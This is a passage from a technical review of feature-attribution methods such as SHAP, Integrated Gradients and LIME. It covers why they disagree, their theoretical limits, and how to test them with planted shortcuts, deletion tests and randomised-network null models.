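Explanations written by language models raise a similar concern. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these shares to 75% and 58%. With arguments both for and against, they were 68% and 47%. The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations create false trust. Their results support this less clearly, because the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Still, one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, and only two-sided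 arguments reduced that number. An analyst who reports just the most convincing explanation gives readers a one-sided argument.

### Explanations that match expectations

People often find an explanation convincing because it agrees with what they already believed. A participant in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) said they would trust the tool more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own researchers did this too, giving high marks to explanations that highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves.

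Showing people several explanations at once doesn't necessarily help. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a credit decision. The participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves showing how the score would change with each feature. They often settled on one explanation and used the others to confirm it, or ignored them if they didn't fit. One participant wrongly read feature importance from the curves, then took a similar SHAP ranking as proof that this was valid. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP display and relied on the curves alone. Nine interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show how someone can look at several explanations and still keep their first answer.

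Not every study finds that explanations make this bias worse. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested cases in which two kinds of explanation disagreed. Participants found the conflicting explanations useful but were no more accurate with them. The researchers suspected that people picked out whatever supported their first opinion, but found no strong evidence that they did so more than with other explanations. Participants tended to keep their first opinion whichever explanations they saw.

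### What expert judgement can contribute

There is a reasonable case for letting experts use their judgement. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs has good reason to suspect a fault. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can help doctors even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone, partly because they overruled more of its mistakes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), heatmaps cut the median error rate of factory workers checking electronic products by four-fifths. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test with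 a smaller benefit. AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that surprising explanations even do harm. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors at a public employment service SHAP explanations of a model's predictions about long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation conflicted with what they already believed about a feature. The researchers attribute this to the conflict drawing attention away from other relevant features.

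These findings are good reasons to care about how people use explanations, but they don't justify choosing the most convincing one as evidence about the model, because the experiments tested whether explanations improved decisions. An expert also knows much more about lungs or loans than about the model. A faithful explanation will tend to look plausible to her if the model has learned what she knows. But if it has learned something else, such as a preference for men, the faithful explanation will look wrong, and she will discard the result most useful to an audit. Similarly, in statistics, Gelman and Loken concede that a researcher may be right that the measure with the significant result is the least noisy, but say it is still wrong to draw conclusions from that measure alone.

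Different cases can call for different methods. A method that scores words may suit a text, while one that scores regions may suit a photograph. Choosing a method for each case does not weaken the evidence if the choice follows a rule that doesn't depend on the explanations, such as using SHAP for tables and LIME for text. The probability of a false story is then that of the chosen method, and a reader can use that method's likelihood ratio without reducing it. Choosing by rolling a die would also preserve the ratio, but it would ignore what the expert knows about the methods.

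She can use her knowledge to write the rule, and she can say that the selected explanation looks wrong as long as she still reports it. But the rule can't include a step such as "use LIME if the SHAP result makes no sense". With two independent methods, that step alone raises the probability of a false story from 0.10 to 0.19.

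## Stating the question before choosing a method

A rule that fixes the method in advance needs a reason for preferring that method. The best reason is that the method computes what the reader wants to know, but often nobody has said what that is. "Which features mattered?" could mean which feature the output is most sensitive to, which one distinguishes an applicant from a typical applicant, or which one the applicant should change. These questions can have different correct answers for the same model, so much of the disagreement between methods doesn't come from error.

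### One score, several right answers

Suppose that a bank scores applicants with the formula

$$f(a, b) = 2a + ab$$

where $a$ is income in units of €25,000 and $b$ is years in work. Alice earns €25,000 and has worked for three years, so $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and her score is 5. Four standard calculations give these attributions:

| Calculation | Income ($a$) | Years in work ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 |
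| Gradient*Input | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, reference (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The gradient is $(2 + b,\ a) = (5, 1)$, and multiplying it by Alice's values gives (5, 3). For this formula, each Gradient*Input score equals the points she would lose if that feature fell to zero, so she would lose 5 without income and 3 without work. The two losses add up to 8, more than her whole score, because both include the 3 points from the term $ab$, which is zero if either feature is zero.

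Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), on which the features are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$:

$$\text{IG}_a = 1\int_0^1 (2 + 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 3.5, \qquad \text{IG}_b = 3\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5$$

The Shapley rule gives the same result. Income adds 2 points if it enters first and 5 if it enters second, which averages 3.5. Work adds nothing if it enters first and 3 points if it enters second, which averages 1.5.

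We can instead compare Alice with an applicant at (1, 1), who has the same income but only one year in work and scores 3. Income then gets no credit for the two-point gap, and work gets all of it. Income, which ranked first with the old reference, now ranks last. Both rankings are right, because the first explains why Alice scores higher than somebody with no income and no work, and the second explains why she scores higher than somebody with the same income but less time in work.

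The gradient depends on units, though not on a reference. If income were measured in thousands of euros, its gradient would be 0.2 instead of 5, and years in work would rank first. None of the other rows would change.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution, the conservation rule, and what it means for a feature to be absent. Most methods involve only some of them.

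A model needs a value for every feature, so a method that computes the score "without income" has to replace income with something, such as zero, the incomes of random applicants, or the incomes of applicants who resemble Alice in other ways. The last two rows of the table differ only in this replacement, called the reference. In an image, Integrated Gradients with an all-black reference assigns black pixels zero attribution, even if the model relies on them.

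The path is the route from the reference to the actual input. If income rises from 0 to 1 first and work rises afterwards, 2 points are attributed to income and 3 to work. If work rises first, all 5 are attributed to income. The total is 5 on every path, but the split between the two features changes. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line, while the Shapley rule averages the two routes that change one feature at a time. They give the same result here, but they differed in the earlier example where the score was the smaller of two numbers.

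The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input a method such as LIME uses, and how much each counts. For example, Alice's application has four copies that keep or zero each feature. The score is 5 with both features kept, 2 with only income kept, and 0 for the other two copies. A linear formula fitted with equal weight on all four has coefficients of 3.5 for keeping income and 1.5 for keeping work. If the copy with both features at zero gets no weight because it is the furthest from Alice's application, the coefficients become 5 and 3. Changing LIME's setting for how quickly weight falls with distance therefore moves its answer between two rows of the table.

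Methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use conservation rules to pass the output's score backwards through a network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. The rule determines how to split each unit's share among the units feeding into it. One LRP rule splits it in proportion to what each unit contributed, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions. Under some LRP rules, a feature that the model doesn't use can still get a non-zero score.

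Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods differ in these choices, the methods' disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. They also turn the choices into a reporting checklist.

### When features are correlated

SHAP has two versions that differ in how they fill in an absent feature. Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, use values from the reference data regardless of the known features. Conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the known features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but the features in a loan application rarely are.

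Suppose that a model gives 10 points to applicants who work full-time and none to anyone else, and never uses gender. Half of the applicants are men. Of the men 80% work full-time, and of the women 40%, so the average score is 6. A woman who works part-time scores 0, and the two versions explain the gap of 6 points differently:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 6 | 6 |
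| Expected score, only gender known | 6 | 4 |
| Expected score, only working hours known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score, both known | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of gender | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value of working hours | −6 | −5 |

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that a feature the model doesn't use always has a marginal value of zero but can have a nonzero conditional value. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the −1 as proof that the model uses gender. But the marginal zero doesn't show that the model treats men and women alike in practice, since men average 8 points and women 4.

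Marginal values can require the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features, where many of the evaluated points lie well outside the training data. Conditional values avoid such points, but they are harder to estimate and spread credit among correlated features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of weight and body-mass index, where only the marginal version can identify which of the two a model uses.

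Researchers have defended each version as the correct one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal values for checking what a model does ("true to the model") and conditional values for studying relationships in the data ("true to the data"). A different version worked better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

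### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple formula $g$ that best imitates the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from (the "neighbourhood"), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (removing one feature at a time) switch features on and off, and penalise differences in output. SmoothGrad adds random noise and penalises differences in gradient. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference also penalises differences in gradient, but uses scaled-down copies of the input. If the scaling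 stays close to 1, it becomes Gradient*Input. The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that uses random noise.

So no explanation is best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that however well a simple formula fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the closest formula of that kind. In the bank's case, the gradient at Alice's application correctly predicts a score of 5.5 if her income rises by a tenth. For an applicant with no income and no work, it predicts −3, but the true score is 0. The (3.5, 1.5) attribution gives the correct score for that applicant but predicts only 5.35 after Alice's rise in income.

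This account also explains why Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient methods split into two opposing pairs on the COMPAS data. Han and colleagues found similar groups with a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy. They then altered the features each method ranked lowest, counting a smaller change in the prediction as a better result. LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient*Input did best when the researchers replaced those features with zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise. Whoever picks the test can therefore influence which method does best, and this is a problem for all tests of faithfulness.

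To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation should, at a minimum, recover the model's weights when the model is linear. Of the eight methods they consider, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous features. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They recommend those three methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for yes-or-no features. They found none of the eight suitable for features with several discrete values.

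The standard is suited to only one of two reasonable questions. The weight is the right answer if the question is how fast the score changes as income changes. But if someone asks how many points Alice's income added compared with no income, the right answer is the weight times her income, and the methods that failed would pass.

### Regions where methods agree

In *GRANITE* (2026), Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues attribute disagreement to interactions and correlations between features, and look for parts of the data where both are weak. Their toy model is $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_4$ tends to follow $x_3$. A method that considers $x_1$ by itself finds no effect, because the positive and negative cases cancel. A method that measures the effect of $x_1$ with all other features present gives $3x_1x_2$. Both methods give $3x_1$ when applied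 only to the cases with $x_2 = 1$, and $-3x_1$ when applied only to the remaining cases. Splitting the data by $x_3$ similarly removes the difference between marginal and conditional results for $x_4$.

GRANITE finds such regions by growing a small decision tree. It tries many ways to split the data in two, recomputes both explanations on each side, and keeps the split that most reduces the total difference between them. Then it repeats the process within each part. For models of hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, one of the main splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. With at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the pair of methods.

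Splitting the data into regions suits effects that change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth changes may require so many regions that the result is hard to read. Splitting also changes the question, because each region supplies its own reference data. An explanation for a Monday then compares it with other working days instead of the whole year. That may well be a better question, but the analyst should state it, especially since GRANITE selected the regions based on the agreement they produce.

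### What some attributions cannot show

A method may be unable to answer even a clear question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP, the version of SHAP that most software computes, have both properties.

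The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the reference. Suppose the reference is 0 and the case is 1. One model's output equals $x$. Another's rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls, following $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the case, so both attributions are 1. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so an applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to increase the feature would be wrong about the second model.

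The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways that a model's output might depend on a feature near the applicant's value, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity the lowest probability of recognising the first. Then

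$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule detects falling outputs at least 90% of the time, then for some model with a rising output it is right at most 10% of the time. Random guessing does as well. The same limit applies to detecting whether the output responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, an inference the values alone don't support.

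The proof assumes a continuous feature, a reference that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a type of model flexible enough to take simple shapes in that neighbourhood, as neural networks usually are. It is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often the inference fails for networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and checking whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

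This theorem limits what anyone can infer from Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores, whether or not the methods disagree. In the one-feature example they agree perfectly, and neither reveals the direction of the effect. Surveys sometimes describe the theorem instead as a clash of axioms. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as proof that no method can have a few reasonable properties at once, so that disagreement is unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP each have both of the properties that the theorem names.

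The proof doesn't cover every case. If the model is linear, attributions do reveal how it behaves, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The proof also excludes conditional SHAP and LIME, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for conditional SHAP, and LIME's exclusion doesn't make it reliable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless one can also assume that the model is simple or the explanation is stable nearby. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple models with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups of features instead.

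The most useful alternative is to query the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help Alice, the bank can change the income in her application and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such queries will detect any sizeable effect, provided there is a limit on how quickly the output can change. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features together with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but for a single feature their formula gives the same detection rate after five queries.

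### Diagnosing a disagreement

When two attributions conflict, an analyst can find out whether they answer the same question before deciding which to believe. These checks extend a short protocol by Sarpong and Commey:

1. Do both methods explain the same output? One may explain the probability of default and the other the probability of repayment, which reverses every sign.
2. Do they use the same features? Scores for pixels and for image regions are not comparable, and neither are scores for "housing" and for separate columns such as "owns" and "rents".
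3. Do they use the same reference? If not, rerun one of them with the other's.
4. Do they treat absence in the same way? Marginal and conditional SHAP often differ when features are correlated.
5. Did each method use enough samples? Rerun both with new random seeds and several times as many samples. If a method's ranking changes as much between runs as it does between methods, the disagreement may be noise.

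The analyst should complete all five checks even if the methods start to agree after the second, because stopping there would be another way of choosing a result based on what it shows. She should also keep the original attributions.

If the methods still disagree after these checks, the cause lies in the remaining choices, and the analyst can learn something about the model from the disagreement. When a model just adds up separate effects of its features, all complete and linear methods with the same reference give the same scores. So if Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP still differ, the features interact, and the analyst can examine how by changing two of them together. A difference between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients is weaker evidence of interaction, because they measure different quantities even for a linear model.

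### Matching the method to the question

The same applicant can raise several questions, and each calls for its own calculation:

| Purpose | Question | Suitable method | Misleading choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Does the model use this feature, and where? | Marginal SHAP to find suspects, then direct changes to the feature | Conditional SHAP, which can give credit to unused features |
| Reasons for a refusal | What separates this applicant from those the bank accepted? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with accepted applicants as the stated reference | A software default, such as zero for every feature |
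| Recourse | What could she change to be accepted? | Counterfactuals limited to possible changes, or responsiveness scores | The highest attributions |
| Reliance on a protected attribute | Would the decision change if only the attribute did? | Changing the attribute alone, for many applicants | A SHAP value near zero as proof of no reliance |

Lenders often use one list of features both to explain a refusal and to show the applicant what could reverse it, which is called recourse. US law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that companies typically take the top features from SHAP or LIME. In one example, none of the four features with the highest SHAP scores could help the applicant, because some, such as age, could not be changed and changing the others would not have reversed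 the decision. Changes to two other features, including monthly income, would have reversed it. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse".

Their alternative, the responsiveness score, is the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the applicant accepted. If she has three loans and could reduce them to two, one or none, and the model would accept her in two of those cases, the score is 2/3. Because the score is calculated for one feature at a time, it can miss solutions that need several changes. If Alice needed both the higher income and the extra years of work to get the loan, each would score zero.

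A feature with a high SHAP score may still be a correct reason for the refusal, even if it is useless as advice. But the phrase "principal reasons" doesn't specify a calculation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined one US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks possible lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. Requiring the reasons to be faithful doesn't settle the calculation either, because one still has to decide what the list is meant to show about the model and which comparisons would test that.

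The simplest and most direct test for a protected attribute is to change only that attribute, as Bob did with the gender in Alice's application. This avoids a problem with marginal SHAP values, which can be zero even when the model uses a yes-or-no feature, although the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover such features. Being a woman might lower the score of most applicants but raise it for those with Alice's income, and the two effects could cancel in the average over orders. The direct test doesn't detect discrimination through correlated features, such as the working hours in the earlier example, where changing gender would have had no effect on any decision. Answering that separate question starts with comparing the scores of men and women.

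## Testing methods on known answers and on networks with nothing to find

When several methods suit the same question, their output on the real cases is a bad basis for choosing among them, because people find false explanations convincing. An analyst can instead try the methods on cases where she already knows the answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) recommends such a "dry run" before anyone explains the real model. The analyst can plant a dependence in a model and see which methods find it, delete the features a method ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes, or run the method on a network that has learned nothing.

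### Planting a dependence

If researchers add a watermark to every photograph of one bird species and train a model to tell it from another, the model might use either the watermark or the birds. If it uses only the birds, an interpretability method that ignores the watermark is right. Zhou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by first assigning the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted them. They then altered only the images with one of the two labels, for example by blurring part of the picture or adding a watermark. A model could then beat guessing only by using the alteration, and 70 of their 100 models reached an accuracy above 95%.

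Nearly all the attribution for these models should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% there on average. The region covered 40% of the image, so evenly spread attribution would have put 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was an equally good clue to the other label. None reliably found the less visible alterations, which people most need help noticing.

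Zhou and colleagues did the same with beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. A network learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used planted words to compare methods on two kinds of network, an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer. They added examples containing made-up words that determined the label, either one word alone or two words in a certain order. To confirm that a network used these words, they checked that it scored close to 100% on new examples of this kind, while a network trained on the original data scored 50%. They then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that were planted ones. These are the results for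 short film reviews:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient (mean) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient*Input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

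The first two rows show the same method with different last steps. Networks represent a word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for one word is also a list, which the analyst has to reduce to a single score. Taking the length of the list worked very well for BERT, and taking the mean worked badly. Changing the reference from zeros to BERT's mask token also raised the precision of Integrated Gradients on single words from 0.29 to 0.71.

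An analyst who tested methods on the LSTM would have chosen Gradient*Input, which was among the worst methods for BERT. On the LSTM, the gradient succeeded with single words but not with pairs. A trial is therefore most useful when it uses the same kind of model and the same settings as the real case, and involves a similar kind of dependence.

A trained network may still use something other than the planted features, or only some of them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes this doubt by setting a network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such networks, each built around one simple behaviour. In one of them, an input of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient*Input must fail there, because it multiplies the gradient by the input and so gives that input a score of zero.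 The collection also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements a method.

Recent papers use planted shortcuts to support new methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a shortcut appeared and checked whether attributions to the real content of the images shrank as the model relied on it less. The correlation was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another for the paper's own method, while three variants of a rival method did not track the change reliably. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a new method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms. Both tests come from the methods' own developers, and the second used groups of at most 15 inputs. A method that raises no false alarms on 15 inputs could still have a true false-alarm rate of 18%.

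Planted cases may not resemble the real one, which is an objection to all these tests. A planted shortcut is usually a single strong clue in a known place, whereas a credit model may combine dozens of weak ones, so success on planted cases is limited evidence of success elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that is unfaithful in a controlled setting can also be unreliable in real use. This is a good reason to drop a method that misses an easy dependence, but only for the setting where it failed, so Gradient*Input's poor results on BERT don't rule it out for an LSTM.

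### Deleting features

A deletion test needs no planted answer, so an analyst can run it on the real model. She replaces the input's features step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked features first. In both tests, an explanation is rated better if the score changes faster.

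As in Han and colleagues' experiment, which method wins depends on how the test replaces feature values. Suppose an applicant's score is $3a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the test favours Gradient*Input, which ranks $b$ first. If the analyst instead adds random noise of the same size to each feature, $a$ changes the score three times as much as $b$, so the test favours the plain gradient, which ranks $a$ first.

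Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Gradient*Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the replacement is uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

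Picard and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from ordinary ones in the network's representation, which bears on Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to tests that use unfamiliar images. Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings, but insertion starts from an image with no content, and 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. A method can do well on insertion by quickly making the image look like a photograph again. In deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images normal. They propose a replacement computed separately for each model, which improves the trade-off.

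A high insertion score may come from a different computation than the one that produced the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests for this by finding the internal channels that supported the prediction on the full image and switching them off during insertion. If the score hardly changes, the network must be using other channels to produce the same output from the partial image.

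Deletion also goes wrong when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a bank accepts anyone with a permanent job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Zhou and colleagues point out that deleting either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, so the test would wrongly show that whichever is deleted first is useless.

Retraining tests avoid giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The analyst deletes the top-ranked features from the whole training set, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls. This measures only whether the remaining data can replace those features, not whether the original model used them. For example, if the original model relied on income but the new one predicts equally well from job grade, income will wrongly appear unimportant.

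### Networks with random weights

A null model is a network with nothing to find. If a method gives the same explanation for it as for the trained network, that explanation can't be describing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues popularised this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compared each method's heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

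The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

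After the researchers randomised several layers of the network, the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient*Input still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores was near zero. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible regardless of what the network computes. Someone judging by eye could have accepted these heatmaps as explanations of a network whose training had been erased.

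The verdicts also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different results for a random network, so it passed. The test is still used, sometimes on little data. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied it to 32 images with a single random seed.

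Passing a test that randomizes the network's weights shows only that the explanation depends on the learned weights. A method that computed the gradient and then reversed every sign would pass as easily as the gradient, though it would get the direction of every effect wrong.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one.

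Méloux and colleagues tested for false findings in a BERT network with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. The correlations were significant at the 5% level for several combinations of layer and direction in the activations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and say that doing so would remove the correlations.

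The probe's result is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. Those patterns do contain the information, but it comes from the text, not from training. The same researchers cite similar results on random networks for sparse autoencoders and circuits.

Their remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and obtains a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. She repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised copies, which gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

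$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as one more draw. Without it, $p$ could be zero, and the false positive rate would exceed the stated rate.

Suppose that a method scores 0.62 on the trained network, and 7 of 100 randomised copies score at least as high. Then

$$p = \frac{7 + 1}{100 + 1} = 0.079$$

If training made no difference to what the method finds, a result at least this extreme would occur about 8% of the time. This misses the usual 5% threshold, which allows at most four copies with results this extreme. The result would have looked much stronger compared with guessing, because an accuracy of 0.62 on 1,000 sentences, half of them positive, is more than seven standard errors above 0.5.

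A result of 0.079 doesn't prove that the network learned nothing relevant. Seven copies in 100 is an estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so the analyst should fix the number of copies beforehand rather than keep adding more until $p$ drops below 0.05. If $p$ had been 0.01, she could have concluded that training contributed something to the score, but not that the network uses the information or that her explanation of it is correct.

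In their appendix, Méloux and colleagues apply the test to probes, using 20 randomised copies for each test. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single copy that matches the trained network is enough to prevent significance. The differences grew in later layers, and a test with more copies might have detected them. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the middle layers still differed significantly from the random copies.

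The third experiment tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. The researchers randomised most of the network but kept its learned word embeddings, the numbers it starts with for each word. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, and only the trained network's final layers clearly contained more than the random copies. This null model tests whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole network would test whether training matters at all.

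### Several explanations that fit equally well

The evidence often fits several incompatible explanations, and comparing the network with random ones can't show which is right. Méloux and colleagues give an example with two internal units, A and B. Each copies an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find the responsible circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

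A further experiment settles it. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Until someone finds them, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, and the uncertainty among them, rather than pick one arbitrarily.

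Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. This is their response to the possible objection that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. They concede that their framework can't stop people from choosing a question that makes their preferred explanation come out best. It only requires them to state the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

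### Quality metrics that disagree

Deletion and insertion are two of many ways to score explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. An analyst can therefore look for a metric on which their favourite method scores best.

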